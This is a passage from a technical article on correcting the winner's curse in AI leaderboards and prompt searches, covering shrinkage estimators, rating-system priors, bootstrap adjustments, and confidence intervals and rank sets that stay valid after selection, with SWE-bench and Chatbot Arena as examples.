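with zero in place of a negative result. If 20 ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points and the noise is 40, the estimate is 2,500 − 1,600 = 900, which makes τ 30 points. The average rating serves as the estimate of m.

The James-Stein estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1961, is a refinement of this. In the version that shrinks towards the average rating R̄, the new rating is

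R̄ + (1 − (N − 3)σ² / Σ(R_i − R̄)²) × (R − R̄)

The simpler method uses N − 1 instead of N − 3 and shrinks too much on average, because an unusually small sum of squares raises the fraction more than an unusually large one lowers it. With four or more candidates and equal, normally distributed noise, the James-Stein ratings have a smaller total squared error on average than the original ratings, whatever the true strengths are. But this is guaranteed only for the total, so the error for one candidate, such as the winner, can still be larger.

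Neither method is ideal when the true strengths don't follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula removes that assumption. Let f(R) be the density of ratings, meaning how common ratings near R are. Each true strength T contributes a bell curve of noise to f, and the slope of that curve at R is its height times (T − R)/σ². Averaging over the true strengths that could have produced the rating R gives

f′(R)/f(R) = (expected T − R)/σ²

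and therefore

expected T = R + σ² × f′(R)/f(R)

At the top of the table, higher ratings are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the formula gives the same answer as ordinary shrinkage.

Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines the formula as a correction for the winner's curse and traces it to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins. Its advantage is that it needs no prior, only the distribution of the observed ratings. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes its use in genetics, where researchers estimate that distribution from the measured effects of a great many gene variants. With only 20 candidates, there may be no other rating near the winner's, so any estimate of the slope there is mostly guesswork.

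### Few candidates, failures and outliers

According to Efron, empirical Bayes methods need many similar estimates to be effective. With a true spread of 30 points and noise of 40, there is about a 37% chance that the ratings of five candidates vary less than noise alone would predict. When that happens, the estimate of τ is zero, and shrinking gives all five the same rating. The chance falls to about 12% with 20 candidates and 0.2% with 100.

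With few candidates, the winner's luck also weakens the correction. A very lucky winner increases the variance of the ratings, which makes them look more reliable, so they are shrunk less. In the bell-curve model, the James-Stein estimator leaves 1/(N − 2) of the original overstatement, which is about 3 points out of 60 with 20 candidates but 12 out of 37 with five. If the developer replaces negative reliabilities with zero, slightly more of the overstatement remains.

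Failed candidates cause a similar problem. Suppose 15 prompts have a true strength of 1500, five broken ones have a true strength of 1300, and every rating has a noise of 40 points. The highest-rated of the 15 has a rating of 1569 on average. The broken prompts make the ratings vary so much that the estimated reliability is about 0.83, so shrinkage lowers the winner's rating only to 1549, which is still 49 points too high. The developer should exclude obvious failures before estimating τ.

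Shrinkage can also underrate an unusually strong candidate. If 19 candidates have a true strength of 1500 and one has a true strength of 1700, the strong one almost always gets the highest rating, and that rating is about right. The estimated reliability is typically about 0.56, so shrinkage lowers the rating to about 1616, 84 points too low. Tweedie's formula with the correct density would leave the rating almost unchanged, because an average candidate would almost never reach 1700 by luck. A developer with only 20 ratings doesn't know that density, but can re-test a candidate that is so far ahead.

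Using other information about the candidates also helps. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) replaces the overall density of results with the density among cases with the same known characteristics. For example, a developer could shrink each prompt's rating towards the average rating of prompts with the same parent.

### When shrinkage changes the winner

If all the ratings are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps them in the same order. It makes the winner's stated rating more accurate but doesn't help the developer choose a better candidate.

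When the candidates have played different numbers of games, the order can change. In even games, the noise variance is about 120,700/n after n games. With τ at 30 points, the reliability is therefore

n / (n + 134)

Suppose three candidates come from a group that averages 1500:

| Candidate | Games | Rating | Reliability | Shrunken rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1590 | 0.16 | 1514 |
| B | 100 | 1560 | 0.43 | 1526 |
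| C | 400 | 1545 | 0.75 | 1534 |

Shrinkage reverses the order, so C is the best choice. Shrinkage treats a candidate with no games as average, whereas ranking by a lower confidence bound penalises newcomers because their ratings are uncertain.

### Priors in Bradley-Terry, Glicko and TrueSkill

A developer can build shrinkage into the rating system itself. In a Bradley-Terry fit, this means adding a bell-curve prior. The computer then looks for the strengths that maximise

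log-probability of the results − Σ(T_i − m)²/(2τ²)

The second term penalises strengths far from the average, so a candidate that has won all five of its games against opponents rated 1500 no longer gets an infinite rating. With m at 1500, it gets 1512 if τ is 30 and 1603 if τ is 100. The prior also automatically accounts for how many games each candidate has played and how strong its opponents were.

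Many fits include a weak prior only to keep the ratings finite. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-logarithm scale is equivalent to a τ of 174 Elo points, which is far too wide to correct the winner's curse among similar candidates.

Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed for chess, gives each player a rating and a "rating deviation" that measures how uncertain the rating is. A newcomer usually starts at 1500 with a deviation of 350. Results move uncertain ratings further than established ones, and a game against an opponent with an uncertain rating counts for less. The deviation shrinks as a player plays more games and grows during inactivity. That growth makes sense for people, but a developer should turn it off for AI models that don't change.

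TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox, works similarly but also handles teams. Each player starts with an estimated skill of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, or about 390 Elo points for players of similar skill. Its leaderboards usually rank players by a lower bound on their skill, which is the estimate minus three standard deviations.

The starting uncertainty in both systems acts as a prior. The table shows roughly how it affects the winner in the 20-candidate example, where the winner's real lead averages 34 points.

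| Method | Standard deviation of the prior | Winner's stated lead |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry without a prior | Unlimited | 93 |
| TrueSkill | 390 | 92 |
| Glicko | 350 | 92 |
| Bradley-Terry with a weak prior | 174 | 88 |
| Any of them with a matching prior | 30 | 34 |

With their usual settings, Glicko and TrueSkill therefore remove almost none of the overstatement. Those settings suit a population ranging from beginners to masters, not 20 versions of one prompt. The stated uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. After 75 games, Glicko's 95% interval for the winner runs from about 1514 to 1670, but it has only about an 80% chance of containing the winner's true strength.

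A developer can fix this by lowering the starting uncertainty to match the real spread of the candidates. But a candidate from outside the group, such as a much stronger new model, will then take longer to reach its proper rating. With τ at 30, it needs about 134 evenly matched games to cover half the distance.

### What an outsider can't know

A company may have tested many private variants and published only the winner on a public leaderboard. An outsider who wants to shrink the winner's rating needs the average and spread of the variants' ratings, but can't see either.

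The spread of the whole leaderboard is a poor substitute for the spread among the variants being compared. If public models have a spread of 100 points and a model has 3,000 votes, its noise is about 6.3 points and the reliability is 0.996. Shrinking then lowers the rating of a model 200 points above the average by less than 1 point, although the best of 27 identical variants is overrated by about 13. The 27 variants aren't independent draws from the whole leaderboard. They are more like the samples in another of Senn's examples, where a researcher splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten samples and reports only the highest average. Senn notes that a Bayesian has to take that selection into account.

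Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculated the correction for someone who sees only the best of several related results. In one of their examples, there are ten candidates, the noise is twice the total spread of true strength, and half of the variance in true strength is common to the whole group, as it might be for variants of one model. If the total spread is 30 Elo points and the published winner is rated 98 points above the average expected in advance, ordinary shrinkage puts its true lead at about 20 points, but the correct estimate is 12. The same rating from a lone variant would suggest that the whole family is strong, but the best of ten often rates that high by luck.

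If the outsider could see all ten ratings, the estimate would need no further correction for selection. Without them, the estimate could be too high or too low. Lu and Deng found that if the candidates share some of their luck but their strengths are unrelated, ignoring the selection makes the estimate too low.

Suppose a company publishes a rating of 1442 based on 3,000 votes. Three different histories could explain it:

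| What the company tested | Best estimate of true strength |
|---|---|
| One model | 1442 |
| 27 variants averaging 1400, with a spread of 20 | 1438 |
| 27 identical variants | 1429 |

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing charities to fund, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people don't understand the uncertainty well. This objection matters little for a developer who can see all the ratings, but it is serious for an outsider, who would have to guess how many variants there were and how much they differed.

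If a leaderboard published the number of variants N and the standard deviation of their ratings D, an outsider could estimate the winner's luck as

e_N · σ² / D

Arena does not publish either number, so outsiders can't make this correction.

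## Corrections and confidence sets that account for selection

Shrinkage requires a reasonable guess at how the candidates' true strengths are distributed. Other corrections, which need no such guess, lower the winner's rating by an estimate of how much luck inflated it, widen the interval around the rating, or replace the single winner with a list of candidates that could be the best.

### Why the usual 95% interval fails for the winner

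Ratings often come with a 95% interval, which runs from 1.96σ below the rating to 1.96σ above it. If someone picks a candidate before the games, the interval contains that candidate's true strength 95% of the time.

Now suppose that N identical candidates have independent, normally distributed noise, and someone looks only at the winner's interval. It misses whenever the luckiest candidate is more than 1.96σ too high. Each candidate has a 2.5% chance of being that lucky, so the winner's interval is right with a probability of

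0.975^N − 0.025^N

where the second term is the tiny chance that every candidate is very unlucky.

| Identical candidates | How often the winner's 95% interval is right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 8 | 82% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 8% |

With two candidates, the interval still has its stated coverage, because the winner's estimated rating is too high more often than usual but too low less often, and the two effects cancel. The coverage formula doesn't contain σ, so playing more games doesn't improve coverage when the candidates are identical. More games narrow the interval, but they reduce the overstatement in the same proportion.

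Real differences between candidates make the problem milder. In the example of 20 candidates, where true ratings have a spread of 30 points and measured ratings have noise of 40 points, the winner's interval contains the winner's true rating about three quarters of the time.

An ordinary confidence interval is still correct for a question fixed in advance. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), such an interval is enough to compare two named models, but anyone who claims that a model is the overall winner must state which models it was compared with and control the error across all of them.

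### Estimating the luck by resampling

If a developer could repeat the contest many times with new questions, they could measure the overstatement directly. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing questions at random from the old ones. Xu and colleagues use the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws m questions from a test of N, where m is smaller than N. The formulas here use n instead of N to avoid confusion with the number of candidates.

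One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test on which 173 AI coding systems tried to fix 500 software problems. The method has six steps:

1. Draw m = 268 of the 500 problems at random, allowing repeats, and keep every system's result on each one. (The number 268 is 500^0.9, rounded down.)
2. Score all the systems on the drawn problems and find the winner.
3. Subtract that system's score on all 500 problems from its score on the drawn ones.
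4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/n), here 0.73, because a score on 268 problems is noisier than one on 500.
6. Subtract the result from the top score in the original ranking.

In step 3, the full set of problems stands in for the truth and the drawn problems stand in for a noisy test. Each draw keeps all the systems' results together, so the method accounts for luck they share. It also works for second and lower places, because the adjustment applies to a position in the table rather than to a particular system.

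### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at ties

The ordinary bootstrap draws as many questions as the original sample contained (m = n). This removes too little of the luck when candidates are equally strong, because their original scores differ only by chance and the bootstrap treats those differences as real. The candidate that was lucky in the original sample is therefore favored in every resample and often wins without being lucky again.

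For identical candidates with independent normal noise, we can calculate the shortfall. A candidate's score in a resample is its true strength plus the original luck, with a standard deviation of σ, plus new luck with a standard deviation of σ√(n/m). The winner's new luck, after the rescaling in step 5, averages

e_N · σ / √(1 + m/n)

whereas the true overstatement is e_N · σ. With m = n, the bootstrap therefore finds only 71% of the overstatement. With 268 of 500 questions it finds 81%, and the share approaches 100% as m/n approaches zero, because the new luck then swamps the old differences.

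The noise in small resamples also hides real differences, so the method can overcorrect when the candidates are far apart. Suppose the ratings of 20 candidates have a noise of 40 Elo points and each resample contains 54% of the data, as on SWE-bench Verified. If the spread of true strength is 30 points, the method removes about 55 of the 60 points of overstatement. If the spread is 100 points, the overstatement is 28 points, but the method subtracts about 34.

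Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias becomes negligible compared with the original bias as n grows, if m grows more slowly than n. They assume that the candidates fall into groups of exactly equal strength with clear gaps between the groups. The proof doesn't determine which m to use for a particular test. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place is 1.12 percentage points with their usual m, but 1.91 points if m is 500^0.4, or 12 problems. Of the six choices of m they compared, their usual one gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 tests they studied.

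### How well the correction works

Two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. Averaging the adjustments for first and second place lowers both scores by 0.90 percentage points. On the other tests, the adjustment ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

| Test | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 |
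| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 |

Xu and colleagues point out that the SWE-bench Verified record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.90 points. Comparing the increases with 0.90 points is only a rough check, because the previous record was inflated too. Judging whether a new leader is really better requires knowing the noise in the difference between the two systems' scores on the same problems.

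When Xu and colleagues applied the correction in their split-half tests, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. On individual benchmarks, the correction sometimes removed too little or too much. The winner's score on LiveBench instruction following was 7.8 points too high, and the method removed only 4.6. On Tau2 Airline it was 4.4 points too high, and the method removed 5.9.

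They also simulated tests resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew the true scores. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Correction | Remaining bias of the winner's score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |

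The methods differ much more in bias than in typical error, because no correction can remove the noise from a test of limited size. Empirical Bayes shrinkage did badly here. It fitted one distribution to all 173 systems, and the many weak systems probably made the top scores look more reliable than they were, as broken prompts do.

Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish these corrections in a standard report called RULER. The report gives the corrected scores, the share of resamples in which each model takes each place, a range of likely places for each model, and tiers of models whose ranges share at least one place. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two systems came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. The top tier contains 13 systems if the ranges cover 80% of the resamples, and 29 if they cover 99%.

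### Intervals that stay valid after selection

A corrected rating still needs a confidence interval. The simplest valid one uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance of error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets an interval with a 0.25% chance of error, which extends 3.02σ either way instead of 1.96σ. The chance that any of the 20 intervals misses the true rating is at most 5%, so the winner's interval contains its true rating at least 95% of the time, whichever candidate wins and even if the candidates' errors are correlated. For a winner rated 1593 with a σ of 40 points, the interval widens from 1515–1671 to 1472–1714.

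This is wasteful when most of the candidates had no chance of winning. Conditional methods instead find the true strengths that are plausible given that this candidate won. If the ratings are independent, the winner's rating follows a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's rating, since a candidate with a lower rating would have lost.

Suppose the winner's rating is 1593. If the runner-up has 1493, the conditional interval runs from about 1507 to 1671, almost the same as the usual interval. If the runner-up has 1583, it runs from about 1000 to 1655. The lower end is so low because a weak candidate that won would probably have won narrowly, as this winner did. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, cite a proof that such intervals have infinite average length.

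Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, in *Inference on Winners* (2024), avoid these huge intervals with a hybrid method. As Zrnic and Fithian describe it, the method first gives every candidate a wide interval that is valid for all of them at once. It then applies the conditional correction, assuming that the winner's true strength lies inside its wide interval. In the example with 20 candidates, if the first step uses a tenth of the 5% error, the final interval can't extend more than about 146 points from the rating. The method requires roughly normal errors with known or estimated covariances. Because the first step uses part of the error, the final interval stays slightly too wide even when the winner is far ahead.

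Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, gives most of the error allowance to candidates near the top:

1. Imagine one possible set of true strengths for all the candidates.
2. Decide how far each rating could reasonably stray from its true strength. The margin for a weak candidate is at least half its distance from the best one, so that large errors in its rating count for little. The remaining candidates share one common margin, made just wide enough that all the ratings stay within their margins 95% of the time.
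3. Keep this set of true strengths if the actual ratings are within the margins.
4. After considering every possible set, report the lowest and highest strength that the winner has in any of the sets that remain.

A computer can't try every set of strengths, but Zrnic and Fithian prove that for each possible strength of the winner, it only has to check one set of strengths for the other candidates.

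Suppose 20 models have each played 3,000 even games, which gives each rating a standard error of 6.3 points. If all 20 have nearly the same rating, the winner's interval extends about 19 points either way. If only three are close together and the rest are at least 100 points behind, it extends about 15 points. If the winner is far ahead of everyone, it extends about 12 points, the same as the usual interval. The method makes this adjustment automatically and allows any dependence between the candidates' errors. It doesn't lower the winner's rating, so a developer who wants a single best estimate still needs another correction.

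### Intervals after a prompt search

These intervals apply to a fixed list of candidates. A prompt search writes new candidates based on how earlier ones did on the same questions, so the list itself depends partly on luck. Zhang and colleagues address this with a method called SIREN, which waits until the search is over, then freezes a shortlist of prompts and uses a pool of questions that the search did not use.

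SIREN splits this pool many times. In each split, it uses the shortlisted prompts' scores on one part to set each prompt's weight, then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other part. To get a confidence interval without rerunning the search, it gives the questions random weights and calculates how much the overall result changes. This change includes each question's effect on both the choice of prompts and their final scores.

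The result describes the average performance of the paper's partly random rule for choosing a prompt. The proof covers a developer who always takes the top prompt only if that prompt has a clear lead. The interval also doesn't account for chance in the search, which could have produced a better or worse shortlist.

### Listing every candidate that could be the best

Users often care less about the winner's exact rating than about whether that model is really the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* resampled the prompts in data modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time.

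The paper's remedy is multiple comparisons with the best, a method that compares each candidate with all the others and removes it from the list only if at least one is clearly better. The threshold for "clearly better" is high enough that the truly best candidate stays on the list at least 95% of the time. To set this threshold, the paper resamples prompts while keeping all the models' answers to each prompt together, so that luck shared by the models cancels in the comparisons. The resulting lists contained between 8 and 35 models.

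When 20 candidates have independent, equally noisy ratings, the list contains everyone within about 3.7σ of the top rating, where σ is the noise in each rating. If the noise is 40 points, the limit is about 149 points. With a spread of true strength of 30 points, about 17 of the 20 candidates typically stay on the list. After 3,000 games each, the limit is about 24 points and only about three candidates remain.

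Choosing the winner can be reasonable even when the list is long. These figures count a winner as wrong even if it is only one point weaker than the best candidate, a difference that hardly matters to a user. The list is more useful when the candidates also differ in price, for example, because a developer can then choose the cheapest one that might still be the best.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* also simulated Chatbot Arena and found that first place was similarly unstable when the ranking came from pairwise votes.

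### Intervals for every rank

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) extends the comparisons to every place in the table. A model that is clearly worse than three others and clearly better than five can't rank higher than fourth or be among the last five. Each comparison requires stronger evidence as the number of models grows.

In their simulations where some models were tied, these intervals contained a model's true rank about 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals from an ordinary bootstrap.

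Neuhof and Benjamini also applied the method to Bradley-Terry ratings of 45 models on Chatbot Arena, using a public dataset of about 140,000 games. The interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained only first place. The next seven models were within 19 points of each other, and the intervals for most of them ran from second to eighth place. One of the seven was the experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had customised for the site, which was rated 1070. The downloadable version was rated 939, with an interval from 35th to 40th place, so the gap between the two was far too large to be luck.

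Each of these intervals is valid for a model named in advance. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that an interval for a model chosen because of its rank needs a stricter correction, one that covers all the models at once. Gemini's 44-point lead was about nine standard errors, so it would easily have remained significant under that correction too.

### Looking at the table while games continue

All of these methods assume that the developer calculates the intervals once, after a number of games fixed in advance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs.

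Their remedy measures evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler. To test whether model A is better than model B, the gambler starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction of the current total, say a quarter, on A at each question. The total grows by 25% if only A answers correctly, shrinks by 25% if only B does, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So the developer can check after every question and stop at any time.

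With many models, Khosravi and Huo run such a bet for every ordered pair. They rule out a complete ordering of the models once the bets that should fail if that ordering is correct have won an average of 20 units. A model's interval consists of its ranks in the remaining orderings. The set of models must be fixed in advance, and every model still in the test must answer the same questions.

### Ratings fitted from pairwise games

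Many of these methods were designed for tests that score each model separately, but in a Bradley-Terry fit, a game between A and B changes their ratings and those of candidates that have played either of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the games, or 30 in a million, could change the top-ranked model. However, they looked for the most influential games, and removing the same number at random would rarely have such an effect.

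Methods that start from ratings and their errors are the easiest to apply to Elo. Fitting the ratings produces a covariance matrix, which describes how noisy each rating is and how the errors are correlated. A developer can use it to simulate thousands of sets of errors and find the margins for the zoom correction or for a list of possible winners. Ignoring the correlations could be misleading. In a large field, two finalists that have played each other especially often tend to be overrated or underrated together, because their direct games measure the gap between them more precisely than their position relative to everyone else. The gap is then less noisy than it would be if their errors were independent.

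The m-out-of-N bootstrap applies directly if every candidate plays the same opponent on the same prompts. AlpacaEval 2 works this way, with an older GPT-4 model as the opponent. The correction from 77.83% to 77.29% lowers the winner's rating by about 5 points under the Elo formula.

If the candidates play each other, the developer could resample games, refit all the ratings each time, and compare the rating of each resample's winner with that candidate's original rating. Xu and colleagues' proof covers average scores, not fitted ratings, and they didn't test this version. Small resamples also bring back the problem of undefeated candidates, whose fitted ratings are infinite.

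Khosravi and Huo's method doesn't apply to pairwise games. For those, they refer to a 2026 method by Gu and colleagues that gives ranks valid at any time, even if the site chooses each pair based on earlier results.

### What the methods need to know about the losers

A developer usually has the results of every candidate, but an outsider may see only the winner.

| Method | What it needs from the rejected candidates | Ratings from pairwise games |
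|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni interval | Only their number | Yes |
| Hybrid interval | Ratings and covariances | Yes, if errors are roughly normal |
| Zoom correction | Ratings and noise | Yes |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | Results on every question | Directly only with a common opponent |
| SIREN | New results for the whole shortlist | Only with a common opponent |
| List of possible winners | Results on every question, or ratings and covariances | Yes |
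| Rank intervals | Ratings and covariances | Yes |

On a public leaderboard, these methods correct only for selection among the public models. If a company chose its published model from several private variants, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported, resampling the public games can't show how lucky that model was compared with the other variants.

The Bonferroni interval is an exception because it requires only the number of variants. For a model with 3,000 even games, it extends about 20 points either way if the company tested 27 variants and 12 points if it tested one. The interval stays valid even if the company used early ratings to design later variants, as long as each variant played fresh games and the company fixed the maximum number of variants in advance. If the company keeps the number of variants secret, an outsider can only try different values, as Yang and Chen do with their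 sensitivity curves.
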